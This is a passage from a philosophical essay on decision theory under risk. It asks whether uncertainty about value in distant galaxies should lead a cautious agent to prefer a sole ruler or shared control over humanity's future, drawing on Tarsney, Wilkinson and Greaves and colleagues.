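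A ceiling on value has very different effects depending on what it limits. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish a ceiling on the value of the whole universe from a ceiling on the difference humanity makes to that value. They argue that a theory with the first kind of ceiling is approximately linear in practice, because humanity can change the value of a vast universe only slightly, and a smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch.

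The utility function 1 − exp(−v/K), for example, never exceeds 1, and K determines how quickly it levels off. The agent ranks C by the sure payoff she would value as much as C.

| K | Sure payoff equal in value to C | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28.3 | P |
| 121.6 | 40.0 | Either |
| 1,000 | 48.8 | C |
| 10,000 | 49.9 | C |

When K is large, C loses roughly 1,250/K units to risk, which is half of C's variance divided by K. If the ceiling applies to a universe with hundreds of futures like ours, K should be in the tens of thousands, so the loss is negligible. Independent background value doesn't change the figures in the table as long as expected utility is finite.

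The approximation can fail if nobody else exists, because our future may then be a large part of the total, and the utility function may bend noticeably across it. It can also fail if the function bends sharply near the universe's actual value, although it is hard to see why it would bend there in particular.

Correlation can make risk aversion matter again even when the curve is almost straight over the part we affect. A concave curve is steeper in bad universes than in good ones. Suppose it is three times as steep in the universe worth −10,000 as in the one worth +10,000. The agent then puts three quarters of the weight on local payoffs in the bad universe and one quarter on those in the good one, as the REU agent did. If good rulers come with good backgrounds, she prefers P by the same 15 units. If the ruler's quality is independent of the background, the difference in steepness affects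 C and P equally, and she chooses C.

A ceiling on total utility does not affect stochastic dominance. As Tarsney notes, dominance depends only on how outcomes rank, and a utility function that always increases with total value preserves their order. However, a limit on how bad the rest of the universe could be prevents C from dominating.

Theories with ceilings also differ in how they combine goods and bads. Some subtract the bads from the goods and then apply the ceiling, which preserves the ranking by net value. Others apply separate curves to the goods and the bads before combining them. If such a theory has a ceiling on goods but none on bads, and the universe is already rich in goods, extra happiness here would add very little, while extra misery would count in full.

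This could reverse the premise that C is better on average. Suppose a sole ruler (C) is equally likely to produce 100 units of good or ten units of bad, while shared control (P) produces 40 units of good. If the background reduces the weight of extra goods to one hundredth but leaves bads at full weight, C is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 10 = −4.5 and P is worth 0.4. The agent should then choose P even without any aversion to risk. But a compromise among many parties would probably contain some bads, which would also count in full.

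A ceiling on the difference we make behaves like the first row of the table. With K = 50, P is certain to achieve 55% of the maximum, while C achieves either 86% or nothing, for an average of 43%. Making the background wider changes none of these figures, because the background isn't part of the difference we make. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that a theory with a high enough ceiling of this kind is nearly linear. They also object that such theories can rank a stochastically dominated option first, a problem shared by other preferences about the difference one makes.

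### Theories that don't add up value

Tarsney's theorems require that an agent can rank two outcomes with the same background by their local parts alone. Average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average welfare, violates this requirement. Adding people with a welfare of 5 improves a world whose average is 3 but worsens one whose average is 8.

Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that many such theories nonetheless behave additively when enough people exist whatever the agent does. For average utilitarianism, the reason is simple. Adding S people with average welfare a to N people with average welfare m changes the overall average by

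S(a − m) / (N + S).

When N is much larger than S, this is roughly S(a − m)/N, so each new life counts in proportion to how far its welfare exceeds m, the background average. Critical-level utilitarianism gives the same ranking if its critical level is set at m. It is an additive theory on which a life improves the world only if its welfare is above some fixed level.

Tarsney and Thomas illustrate the effect of a background population with ten billion people who each have a welfare of 1. One option raises everyone to 2, and another creates new people with a welfare of 1.5. If no one else exists, average utilitarianism ranks the first option higher however many people the second would create. With 100 billion new people, for example, the averages are 2 and about 1.45. But if ten billion others exist in either case, with an average welfare of 0, the averages are 1 and about 1.33, so the second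 option ranks higher. By Tarsney and Thomas's formula, a background of about 4.3 billion such people is enough to reverse the ranking.

Variable-value theories, on which extra lives matter less as the population grows, also approach the same critical-level ranking, though Tarsney and Thomas cannot give a general figure for how large the background population must be. Several egalitarian theories approach prioritarianism, which adds up welfare but gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off.

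These results extend to control of the future only if the background population is large compared with the population at stake. Tarsney and Thomas point out that the more consequential a choice is, the fewer people there are whose existence and welfare it cannot affect. Past life on Earth is again far too small, so nearly all of the background population would have to come from other civilisations.

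Members of interstellar civilisations could easily outnumber everyone else. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that the average biosphere produces 10²³ wild animals, and that one biosphere in a million gives rise to an interstellar civilisation of 10³⁵ individuals. Members of those civilisations would then outnumber the animals by a million to one. The average welfare of these members could be very high, very low or anything in between.

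That average matters because it changes what C and P are worth. Suppose shared control leads to 80 units of population with a welfare of 0.5, a good ruler leads to 100 units with a welfare of 1, and a bad ruler leaves nobody. Total welfare is then 40, 100 and 0, as before. If the background population is large, an average utilitarian has to subtract its average welfare from each person's welfare.

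| Average welfare elsewhere | Value of P | Value of C with a good ruler | Expected value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 | 60 | 30 |
| 0 | 40 | 100 | 50 |
| −0.5 | 80 | 150 | 75 |

If life elsewhere is fairly good, C's advantage is large enough that the agent with r(p) = p² would choose it even in isolation, valuing C at 15 and P at 8. If life elsewhere is miserable, P has the higher expected value because it reliably adds people who are better off than the average. Convergence to an additive theory therefore doesn't guarantee that C remains better on average.

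Tarsney and Thomas's theorems also compare outcomes with a known type of background, not gambles. Someone unsure about the background average is unsure how much each local future is worth. Suppose the average is equally likely to be close to 0.4 or close to −0.5, and varies smoothly around each figure. C then leads by 8.5 in expected value. The agent with r(p) = p² gives three quarters of the weight to the universe with the negative average, where P is better, so C's lead falls to 1.75. Non-additivity has much the same effect here as correlation.

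Geometric rank-discounting, one of the theories that Tarsney and Thomas examine, never becomes additive in the ordinary way. It ranks people from worst off to best off and multiplies each person's welfare by a weight that shrinks at a constant rate along the ranking. In a large population, slightly better-off people can rank so far from the worst off that their gains hardly count. If enough people elsewhere have a welfare of 100, the theory prefers adding two people at 99 over adding one at 98 and one at 1,000.

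A defender of shared control might welcome this if she expects a bad ruler to create the worst lives, because the theory would give those lives overwhelming weight whatever a good ruler could achieve. But the theory also implies that adding an excellent life, along with any number of even better ones, can make the world worse merely because many slightly better lives already exist. Tarsney and Thomas consider that conclusion crazy, and it is a strong objection to resting an argument against sole rule on this theory.

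### Caring mainly about Earth-originating life

An agent who gives no weight to life from elsewhere has too little background uncertainty to support C. Most people who favour their own kind are less extreme, and might give a distant alien's welfare a tenth or a hundredth of the weight they give a human's.

If an agent gives value elsewhere only partial weight, the background distribution narrows in proportion to that weight. Suppose that at full weight the background follows a Laplace distribution with b = 1,000, ten times the value of the best future under a sole ruler. C still dominates P if the agent gives value elsewhere at least 12% of full weight. With r(p) = p², she chooses C if the weight is at least about 5%.

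The more civilisations there are, the less she has to care about each to prefer C. If 100 others are each independently worth 100 or 0, with equal probability, their total has a standard deviation of 500. The agent with r(p) = p² then switches to C at a weight of about 13%. With 10,000 others, about 1.3% is enough. The argument for C can therefore apply even to a strongly partial agent if the universe is crowded. If it is very crowded, she would have to be almost completely indifferent to the rest of it to prefer P because of risk.

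People may also be unsure whether distant strangers matter. If an agent treats moral uncertainty like any other kind, and thinks our own future matters equally whether or not distant strangers do, a chance that nothing elsewhere counts has the same effect as a chance that nothing elsewhere exists. Suppose she gives each possibility a 40% probability and considers them independent. The chance that the background contributes nothing is then 64%, just above the 63% at which the agent with r(p) = p² switches to P. Together the two doubts favour shared control, though neither would be enough by itself.

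### Infinite worlds

Present measurements don't rule out an infinite universe, which could contain infinitely many inhabited planets. If its total value is infinitely positive, adding 100, 40 or 0 doesn't change it. If it contains infinite amounts of both good and bad, the total may be undefined, because adding the same items in a different order can give a different result.

Infinite value threatens more than the argument from risk. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, point out that infinite value in the future is a problem for many theories that support longtermism, the view that improving the far future is extremely important. For example, total utilitarianism without risk aversion would apparently rank none of our options above the rest. C would then lose its advantage in expected value and could not be said to dominate P.

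Tarsney regards infinity as the most serious objection to his argument that the size of the universe gives our uncertainty large tails. He assumes that the correct theory of value can meaningfully compare infinite worlds, but concedes that how his results extend to them depends on the theory. Philosophers still disagree about the basics of how to compare such worlds. He adds that infinite worlds are at least as much of a problem for expected value reasoning as for reasoning from dominance.

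He also offers a partial solution. Suppose the world has a 45% chance of infinite positive value, a 45% chance of infinite negative value and a 10% chance of a finite value, which will be 10 or 11 depending on what the agent does. Expected value is undefined for both options, but the option that leads to 11 still stochastically dominates the other. If an agent can't change the chances of the infinite outcomes, she can choose as if the world were finite. Tarsney extends this to worlds with infinite amounts of both good and bad by treating them as incomparable with all the others.

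On this approach, C dominates P if it does so conditional on the universe being finite, even if a finite universe is unlikely. The astronomer's prior already assumes a finite universe, so Tarsney's argument for large tails applies here. REU does not help, because its formula would start from minus infinity and then add an infinite improvement. The agent can then rely only on dominance, and if a substantial chance that we are alone prevents dominance, the theory does not require her to choose C.

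But the approach works by treating every infinite world of a given kind as equally good. Two infinite universes that differ only in whether humanity flourishes would have the same value, which is very hard to accept. Tarsney himself finds this way of representing infinite worlds deeply unsatisfying.

Tarsney and Wilkinson note that discounting the future exponentially avoids some of the difficulties but gives much less support to longtermism. It would also make control of the long-term future less important, since most of what a ruler could achieve lies far ahead. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Eternal futures and finite agency*, a later version of their work argues that we can still act meaningfully by influencing finite parts of an infinite world.

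A natural way to develop that thought is to compare worlds that are identical outside our reach by what happens within our reach. An infinite world is then better by 60 under a good ruler than under a compromise, and worse by 40 under a bad ruler. On this view our choices still matter, but whether the argument for C still works depends on how to compare worlds that differ outside our reach.

Suppose such worlds are incomparable, and consider any background with a positive probability. Whenever that background obtains, P leads to a world at least as good as that background plus 40. C does so only if the ruler is also good, which halves the chance. To dominate, C must be at least as likely as P to lead to a world at least as good as any given outcome. C therefore doesn't dominate, however many other backgrounds are possible, even if it would dominate in every finite universe. A risk-averse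 agent may then choose P, much as she could when there was no value elsewhere.

Suppose instead that we rank infinite worlds first by value per galaxy, and that our choices matter only when worlds tie. If the agent's uncertainty about value per galaxy is smooth, exact ties have zero probability, and every option has the same chance of reaching any given level in the ranking. So C cannot dominate P, and neither can an option that would certainly improve our future and change nothing else.

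To extend Tarsney's result, a theory would have to make finite trade-offs between infinite worlds. For instance, it would have to imply that one infinite background is better than another by exactly 60 units, so that a good ruler in the worse universe would offset the difference. The agent's uncertainty would also have to spread widely over differences of that size.

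## Should places we can never affect bear on who governs here?

In every version of the argument for C, what a cautious agent should do depends on galaxies that no ruler here will ever reach. Many people will think this is a mistake. People living under a tyrant gain nothing if a distant civilisation flourishes, and nobody drafting a constitution would think they needed to study distant galaxies first. Tarsney acknowledges that, on his view, whether someone must take a risk in a life-or-death situation can depend on her uncertainty about beings she will never meet, whose lives make no difference to the local effects of her choice. He grants that this is counterintuitive, and he uses a simpler case to make it less so.

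### Methuselah's Box

In one thought experiment, Methuselah is the only sentient being who will ever exist, and his life so far has been neutral. He must choose between 100 years of happy life for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 1,500 happy years and a 90% chance of none. The gamble has the higher expected value, 150 years against 100, but Tarsney thinks either choice is permissible. Zhao advises letting the whole series of one's choices guide each of them, but this doesn't help Methuselah because he makes only one choice.

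The next version of the case adds a magic box that generates a random number after Methuselah has chosen. He receives that many extra years of happy life, or of unhappy life if the number is negative. The number comes from a Cauchy distribution centred on 0 with a scale of 10,000, so half the time it lies between −10,000 and 10,000. Methuselah lives only the net total. If he gets 1,500 years from his choice and −2,000 from the box, he has 500 unhappy years.

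The box removes the guarantee of at least 100 happy years that Methuselah could have cited in defense of the safe option. His chance of getting at least 100 is now 50% if he plays safe and about 50.16% if he takes the risk, and the risky option also gives him a better chance of reaching every other total. The risky option therefore stochastically dominates the safe one, and Tarsney concludes that Methuselah ought to take it. Replacing the Cauchy distribution with a Laplace distribution would also make the risky option dominant, provided the scale is about 1,580 years or more.

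Tarsney then extends the reasoning to two other people. Alice is a utilitarian who cares only about total happiness. She can either produce the equivalent of 100 happy years for certain or take a 10% chance of producing the equivalent of 1,500. Her uncertainty about welfare in the rest of the universe has the same shape and width as the uncertainty about Methuselah's box. She doesn't care who lives the happy years or where, so her choice is the same as his in every way that matters to her.

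Bob has a more ordinary outlook and recognises many kinds of reasons, which might include keeping promises and being a good friend as well as the value of the world. Tarsney measures Bob's options by their "choiceworthiness", the total strength of the reasons for choosing them, and gives him the same numbers. The risky option then gives Bob a better chance of reaching any given degree of choiceworthiness. Tarsney thinks Bob must therefore take the risk too, because equally choiceworthy options are equally worth choosing, whatever mixture of reasons supports them.

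### Where a critic can resist

The step from Methuselah to Alice is hard to fault. If she thinks a gain of 60 units in another galaxy would fully compensate for a loss of 60 here, she has no reason to treat distant value differently from the years in the box. The same is true when Alice is choosing between C and P, as long as her uncertainty is wide enough compared with the stakes.

People who aren't utilitarians may refuse that trade. Methuselah gets every year in the box, so a high number there makes up for a disappointing result from his choice, but nothing that happens in another galaxy compensates the subjects of a bad ruler here. Tarsney's theorems assume that local and background value add up, so the figures of 100, 40 and 0 express rates of exchange between value here and value elsewhere. The theorems don't apply to someone who rejects all such exchanges, because she isn't choosing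 between totals.

Bob's case is more open to dispute. Flourishing galaxies would exist under both C and P, so they seem to give him no reason to choose either. If choiceworthiness measures only the reasons that favour one option over another, the background doesn't count and C doesn't dominate. Tarsney's argument works only if a good background makes *both* options more choiceworthy. That makes sense if an option's choiceworthiness includes the value of the whole resulting world, but a pluralist like Bob could reasonably deny that it does.

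A critic can also point out that Methuselah knows exactly how his box works. Tarsney assumes throughout that agents can assign precise probabilities to everything relevant to their choices. But an agent deciding who should govern may find it reasonable to use any of several very different distributions for the rest of the universe. If C dominates P under some of them and not under others, she lacks the conclusive reason that Methuselah has.

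### The Egyptology objection

Ethicists have long made a similar complaint about average utilitarianism. That view ranks worlds by average welfare, so a couple deciding whether to have a child might need to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were. More recently, philosophers have raised this "Egyptology objection" against theories of risk. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson traces an early version to Nick Beckstead in 2013 and presents a more general one.

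The objection rests on separability, the principle that if one option is at least as good as another, it should remain so when we add the same unaffected events to both. Theories of risk violate this principle in different ways.

| Way of ranking C and P | Can a known background change the ranking? | Can uncertainty about the background change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | No | No |
| Square-root utility | Yes | Yes |
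| Exponential utility | No | Only by making expected utilities infinite |
| REU with r(p) = p² | No | Yes |
| Stochastic dominance alone | No | Yes |

Expected value theory does best at keeping places we can't affect from bearing on the choice, because C is worth 10 more than P on average whatever exists elsewhere. But if an agent's uncertainty about value elsewhere follows a Cauchy distribution, which has no average, the average total is undefined for both options. She can then rank them only by the average difference between them.

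The square-root agent is like the couple studying Egypt, because her choice depends on how much value actually exists elsewhere. The REU agent's position is stranger. Suppose her background is Laplace with a scale of 1,000, so that she chooses C. If she first learned the exact value of the rest of the universe, she would choose P whatever that value was, because a known amount adds equally to the scores of both options. Choosing C now adds 49.4 to her score, while learning the value and then choosing P adds 40. She would therefore give up to 9.4 units of value to avoid learning it before she decides.

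This conflicts with the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists for expected utility theory. Roughly, if you ought to choose an option supposing that something is true, and also supposing that it is false, and you can't influence which it is, then you ought to choose that option. Unlike the REU agent, an expected utility maximizer with finite expected utilities who ranks C above P under uncertainty would also choose C if she knew the background value was a particular one, for at least one possible value.

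In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) raise the objection against theories they call timid. A timid theory implies that, in some cases, no increase in a payoff can make up for a slight decrease in its probability. Expected utility theory is timid if utility has an upper limit. If good events long ago in remote galaxies had already brought the world close to that limit, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would achieve almost nothing.

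The main example applies to timid theories of every kind. With some probability p, a certain number of people exist in another galaxy, beyond our influence. A small project would create the same number of people here with a tiny probability q, and would succeed only if the other galaxy is empty. A large project would create a trillion times as many people, with a probability more than a trillion times greater, and would succeed if and only if the people in the other galaxy exist. The large project seems obviously better.

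For some numbers, however, a timid theory applied to totals implies that the large project is not better. The small project raises from p to p + q the chance that at least the original number of people exist. The large project leaves that chance at p, but makes the total vastly larger if those people do exist.

This argument is weaker against the REU agent. Beckstead and Thomas point out that her theory isn't timid unless utility has an upper limit, because a large enough payoff can make up for any reduction in its weight. They also allow that modest violations of separability might be acceptable. In the choice between C and P, uncertainty about the background moves the REU agent between options with expected values of 50 and 40, which is modest compared with ignoring a project a trillion times larger.

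### Why irrelevance favours the gamble

Anyone who accepts the dominance principle must draw the opposite conclusion from the irrelevance of distant galaxies to the one a defender of P might want. The defender might use the Egyptology objection against Tarsney, arguing that if distant galaxies are irrelevant, they can't turn a permissible choice into an impermissible one.

Suppose an agent would choose P if nothing existed elsewhere. If independent background value makes no difference, she must also choose P when the background follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 150. But C dominates P against that background, so she must give up either the dominance principle or her preference for P in an empty universe. The same reasoning applies to any two bounded gambles with different expected values, because some thick-tailed background makes the one with the higher expected value dominant.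 An agent who accepts dominance and thinks independent backgrounds never matter must therefore rank all such gambles by expected value, even when nothing else exists.

Tarsney avoids this result by rejecting separability. He thinks Methuselah may play safe without the box and must take the risk with it. That lets him permit caution in a small universe, but he has to accept the dependence on remote facts that proponents of the objection find absurd. A defender of expected value can avoid this dependence, but if value has no upper limit, expected value theory implies what Wilkinson calls fanaticism, the view that it is worth giving up any finite amount of value for any chance, however small, of a large enough prize. Wilkinson uses the Egyptology objection to argue for fanaticism, but many people find it at least as hard to accept as the relevance of distant galaxies.

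Separability also fails in some cases that don't involve caution. Wilkinson discusses a proof by Jeffrey Russell that uses the St Petersburg game, which pays 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛, and so on without end. Let H be the option of playing the game if a fair coin lands heads and getting nothing otherwise, and let T be the same option for tails. H and T give the same chances of the same prizes, so they are equally good.

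Now suppose the background also pays whatever H pays. H and the background together pay double on heads and nothing on tails, while T and the background together pay the ordinary prizes however the coin lands. The second combination has an even chance of paying 2, while the first has an even chance of paying 0. Their other prizes match, so the second dominates. Adding the same background to two equally good options has made one combination better than the other.

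The example shows that separability and stochastic dominance can't both hold without restriction. But it relies on prizes of unlimited size and on a background that depends on the same coin as the options. C and P have limited payoffs, and the background in Tarsney's argument is independent of them. An agent can therefore restrict separability to choices with limited payoffs and an independent background, and the restricted principle still favours C. Wilkinson likewise argues that a careful version of the Egyptology argument survives Russell's proof.

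### Judging the choice by itself

Some people will prefer to judge C and P by their local payoffs alone. This is narrow framing, which economists have studied mostly in choices about money. Mu and colleagues show that, at plausible levels of background risk, no theory of choice can combine refusing small favourable gambles, respecting stochastic dominance and taking background risk into account. Their proof covers every preference that respects dominance, including those that don't maximize expected utility and those that aren't averse to risk.

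One of their examples is an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10. Accepting the bet dominates refusing it if the person's other wealth has a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of at least $156. The same is true for a logistic distribution, another bell-shaped curve with exponential tails, if its standard deviation is at least $200. Someone with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the US stock market faces a standard deviation of about $1,000 over a single day. Thick tails aren't needed if the person has limited liability, meaning her wealth can't fall below some floor.

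Most of the wealthy bank clients refused such bets. Mu and colleagues favour narrow framing as the explanation for such refusals, because few economists want to give up dominance. They take the refusals as evidence that a theory of how people actually choose must include narrow framing. They also cite Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker's finding that narrow framers whose preferences don't have constant absolute risk aversion will make choices that, taken together, violate dominance.

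P may seem prudent only because people picture humanity's future as if nothing else existed, much as the bank clients may have pictured a $550 bet as if they owned nothing else. But a client owns both her winnings and her other wealth, so she has little reason to consider them separately, whereas nobody here can draw on value in distant galaxies.

Even so, a cautious agent with a wide, thick-tailed background must either choose C or must ignore the background and choose P, which is dominated. With a Laplace background of scale 1,000, C would still dominate P if both of C's outcomes were 8 units lower, at 92 and −8. Measured by how far C could be lowered and still dominate, her caution loses her more than 8 units out of a possible gain of 10.

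By another measure, an agent loses little by choosing an option that C dominates. With the same background, C never raises the chance of reaching any given total by more than about half a percentage point. With a scale of one million, the largest difference is about 0.0005 percentage points. As the background widens, C's dominance becomes more secure, but C makes less difference to the chance of reaching any particular total. An agent might say that she finds a dominated option acceptable when the difference is so small.

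That reply applies too widely, because anything we do here looks small when measured against a wide enough universe. With a scale of one million, P raises the chance of reaching any given total by at most about 0.002 percentage points compared with a future worth nothing. If changes that small don't matter, the agent has no reason to prefer shared control to an empty future either.

### Small worlds and grand worlds

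Decision theorists distinguish between a small-world description of a choice, which covers only its immediate possible results, and a grand-world description, which also includes everything else the agent cares about. Tarsney notes that earlier arguments about grand-world choices, including Thoma's, mostly assumed that the background was bounded or thin-tailed, and considered only a narrow range of attitudes to risk. His argument covers every attitude to risk that respects dominance.

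Defenders of the grand world can apply a test from the debate over lifetimes of gambles. Under that test, an agent may judge a choice in isolation only if a fuller view would give roughly the same answer. The choice between C and P fails the test if the background is wide enough.

Counting only the value we can affect doesn't remove the difficulty. Beckstead and Thomas mention this approach, which considers only one's causal future (the places and times one's actions could influence), and refer to a long debate about its problems. One problem is that the expansion of space keeps carrying galaxies out of our reach, so a civilisation could stop counting from one day to the next. That might change who ought to govern here, even though nothing had happened to that civilisation or to us.

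The best case for the small world rests on whose interests are at stake. A trustee who manages a child's only savings might be unsure how much money strangers in another country have, and the uncertainty might far exceed the amount in the trust. That wouldn't justify gambling with the savings, because the child couldn't live on the strangers' money if the gamble failed. Someone who decides how humanity will be governed might likewise see herself as a trustee for the people who will live with the result.

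A trustee of this kind rejects only part of the dominance principle. As Mu and colleagues explain, respecting stochastic dominance amounts to caring only about the probabilities of the various totals and preferring an option that is at least as good however things turn out. The trustee can refuse C and still accept the second condition, because C is worse than P whenever the ruler is bad. She rejects the first condition because she cares whether a total comes about through the lives of the people she represents or through the good fortune of strangers.

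An agent who is averse to risk in the total value of the world can't use this defence. She holds that the total is what matters, so she can't leave most of it out. She can still prefer P if she thinks there is a substantial chance that nothing of value exists elsewhere, but then she is including the background value and disputing its probability distribution. The trustee has a principled reason for leaving it out, as does someone averse to risk in the difference she herself makes, but neither is averse to risk in the total.

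The comparison with a trustee is most convincing for people who are already alive when power changes hands. Most people who might live in the long-term future would exist under one arrangement but not another. If the bad outcome under C is a future with nobody in it, the trustee can't object on behalf of people who would suffer there, because there would be none.

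## Why does risk aversion about the difference we make resist the result?

A trustee leaves distant galaxies out of her reasoning because she represents the people who will live here, while an agent who is averse to risk in the difference she makes leaves them out because they will be the same whether or not she acts. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* describes this second attitude as an aversion to doing harm or no tangible good. An agent with this attitude can choose P without examining her uncertainty about the rest of the universe, but an agent who is averse to risk in the total has to examine it first.

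### Subtracting the background state by state

To find the difference she makes, the agent takes the total value if she acts and subtracts the total value if she does nothing, separately for each possible state of the world. Suppose humanity will die out if she does nothing, leaving a local payoff of 0, and the rest of the universe is worth either +10,000 or −10,000.

| Background | Ruler under C | Total if she does nothing | Total under C | Total under P | Difference under C | Difference under P |
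|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 10,000 | 10,100 | 10,040 | 100 | 40 |
| Good | Bad | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,040 | 0 | 40 |
| Bad | Good | −10,000 | −9,900 | −9,960 | 100 | 40 |
| Bad | Bad | −10,000 | −10,000 | −9,960 | 0 | 40 |

The last two columns are the same for good and bad backgrounds because the background cancels when we calculate the difference the agent makes. If X is the local payoff and W is the value of the background, that difference is (X + W) − (0 + W) = X. With r(p) = p², she therefore scores C at 25 and P at 40, as she would in an otherwise empty universe.

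Background uncertainty has no effect on the difference-making agent because she subtracts the background value before applying her risk function. It therefore doesn't matter to her how widely the background value varies, how thick its tails are, how likely it is that nobody else exists, or whether value elsewhere is correlated with the quality of rulers here. A universe-wide agent applies her risk function to the totals instead, so most of her caution goes to cases where the background is bad.

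Tarsney extends his conclusion to agents who follow Buchak's theory, but only if they give weight to the total value of the world. His conclusion therefore doesn't extend to someone who applies Buchak's formula only to the difference they make.

Caring about the difference we make does not favour P unless we are also risk-averse about it. The average difference is 50 under C and 40 under P, so someone who is risk-neutral about the difference they make chooses C.

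In comparing C and P, the relevant difference is between the outcomes with and without the agent's action, regardless of who performs the good deed. Greaves and colleagues describe Jacinta, who jumps into a pond to save a child before Abdullah, a better rescuer, can do so. She directly causes the rescue, but the outcome is no better than it would have been without her, and perhaps worse, so this comparison would count against her jump.

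### Preferring a dominated option

Greaves and colleagues define pure benevolence as preferring one thing to another exactly when the first is better. They test difference-making risk aversion against that standard with "Swap and sweeten", an example that uses a fair coin. The table gives the total value of the world, where x is a small positive number.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
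| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |

Without the x, A and B would offer the same even chance of 10 or 20, with the sides of the coin swapped. Adding x improves B's better outcome, so B stochastically dominates A. But A makes a difference of 10 however the coin lands, while B makes a difference of 0 or 20 + x. An agent who applies r(p) = p² to the difference she makes scores A at 10 and B at (20 + x)/4, so she prefers A whenever x is below 20. If x is 19, she prefers a world worth 10 or 20 to one worth 10 or 39, each at even odds.

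The square-root agent has the same threshold of 20. Greaves and colleagues give 2.5, which is correct for a variant they also use, in which x is added to both of B's outcomes.

The same conflict arises with C and P, even though no coin determines what happens if the agent does nothing. Against a Laplace background with a scale of 150, C dominates P in total value, but the difference-making agent still chooses P. She cannot accept the dominance principle for the value of the world, although she respects dominance among the differences she makes and never chooses an option that is worse in every state.

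Greaves and colleagues think that a purely benevolent person must favor an option that merely moves probability from worse outcomes to better ones, because it is an improvement as far as the world is concerned. They conclude that difference-making risk aversion is not purely benevolent, though not that it is always wrong. In the version published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, they also stress that a person can think in terms of making a difference and still be benevolent, provided she avoids the pitfalls they describe.

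### Collective defeat

People who each avoid risk in their own contribution can together produce a result that they all recognise as worse. Greaves and colleagues illustrate this with Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Each safe project saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing x lives. Each risky project saves four lives or none, with equal probability. If both choose the risky project, exactly one will succeed.

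With r(p) = p², each man scores his risky project at 4 × ¼ = 1 and his safe project at 2 − x, so both choose the safe project if x is below 1. If x is 0.9, together they achieve the equivalent of saving 2.2 lives, when they could have been certain of saving four. Neither man has a reason to switch even if he expects the other to take the risk, because the other's project doesn't change the difference he makes.

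Benevolent people can also fail to get the best result. Two friends who can't phone each other may go to different restaurants, or meet at the one they both like less. Greaves and colleagues attribute such failures to false beliefs or poor communication, and they define "strong collective defeat" to exclude these cases. It occurs when the agents have the same beliefs about the state of the world, but every Nash equilibrium is certain to lead to a worse outcome than some other combination of choices would have. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody would prefer to change her own choice given what the others do.

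Expected utility maximizers who share a utility function can't suffer this kind of defeat, because they all agree on which combination of choices has the highest expected utility, and nobody would want to depart from it. But people who care only about total value can still suffer it if some are more risk-averse than others. Greaves and colleagues suggest that benevolence may require one particular attitude to risk, or that such cases may be another coordination failure.

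Greaves and colleagues admit that the argument from collective defeat isn't conclusive. Neither Rio nor Renzo can change what both of them do, which might seem to excuse each man's choice. They reply that benevolence counts as a virtue because people who have it normally make things go better, and that this should remain true when many people have it.

### Ten thousand civilisations

If many civilisations face the choice between C and P, each one's aversion to risk in its own contribution can make the overall outcome much worse. None of the papers applies this point to the question of who should govern. Suppose there are 10,000 civilisations, each will die out if it does nothing, and the quality of each sole ruler is independent of the others.

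If every civilisation chooses shared control (P), the total is certain to be 400,000. If every civilisation chooses sole rule (C), the total averages 500,000, with a standard deviation of 5,000. The total under P is 20 standard deviations below that average, so the chance that P would do better is less than one in 10⁸⁵. Yet a civilisation with r(p) = p² that considers only the difference it makes scores P at 40 and C at 25, so it chooses P. If all of them reason this way, they give up the equivalent of about 1,000 good futures.

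If an agent with the same risk function chose for all 10,000 and cared about the total, she would score C for everyone at about 497,200. Even if she judged each policy by the worst of a million draws, C would score about 476,000. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion could still prefer P for everyone.

This example falls just short of strong collective defeat, because there is a tiny chance that far more than half of the rulers are bad. If the civilisations were linked so that exactly half of the rulers had to be good, universal C would certainly produce 500,000, and the defeat would be strong. But a single shared fact might make every ruler good or every ruler bad. Universal C would then be a gamble between 1,000,000 and 0, which an agent with r(p) = p² would value at 250,000. Shared control would then be the cautious choice for the whole group as well.

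Civilisations averse to risk in the total could also get stuck with universal P. If one civilisation expected all the others to choose P, and there was no other uncertainty, the background would be a known amount and that civilisation would choose P too. But it would switch to C if it expected at least two others to choose C, so universal C is also a Nash equilibrium. For civilisations averse to risk in their own difference, universal P is the only equilibrium.

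This reasoning counts only what a civilisation causes. Under evidential decision theory, its choice is also evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose, and Wilkinson argues that even a weak correlation matters if there are enough such agents. One might object that an agent can already predict the others' choices from her own desires, so her choice adds no evidence. Wilkinson replies that her choice is also evidence of how agents like her respond to those desires.

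If an evidential agent counts those other choices as part of the difference she makes, value elsewhere no longer cancels out. If 100 of the 10,000 civilisations will make the same choice as she does, whatever it is, she compares 101 independent plays of C, which score about 4,770 with r(p) = p², with 101 sure payoffs of 40, which score 4,040. Eight matching choices, including her own, would be enough for her to prefer C.

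### What would have happened otherwise?

Everything so far assumes that humanity will die out if the agent does nothing. With r(p) = p², other baselines give different results.

| If the agent does nothing | Score of C | Score of P | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out | 25 | 40 | P |
| Shared control continues | −15 | 0 | P |
| A sole ruler takes over | 0 | −35 | C |

In the second row, replacing shared control with a sole ruler gains 60 or loses 40, for a score of −40 + 100 × ¼ = −15. In the third, preventing the takeover gains 40 or loses 60, for a score of −60 + 100 × ¼ = −35.

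The agent thus tends to favor whatever would happen without her intervention. She will replace a coming sole ruler with shared control only if P is worth more than 75, which is 50% more than C's expected value, and she will replace shared control with a sole ruler only if P is worth less than 25. This is a problem for a defender of P, because people worry most about concentrated control when they expect somebody to seize power. If the seizure will succeed unless the agent intervenes, her risk aversion counts against intervening.

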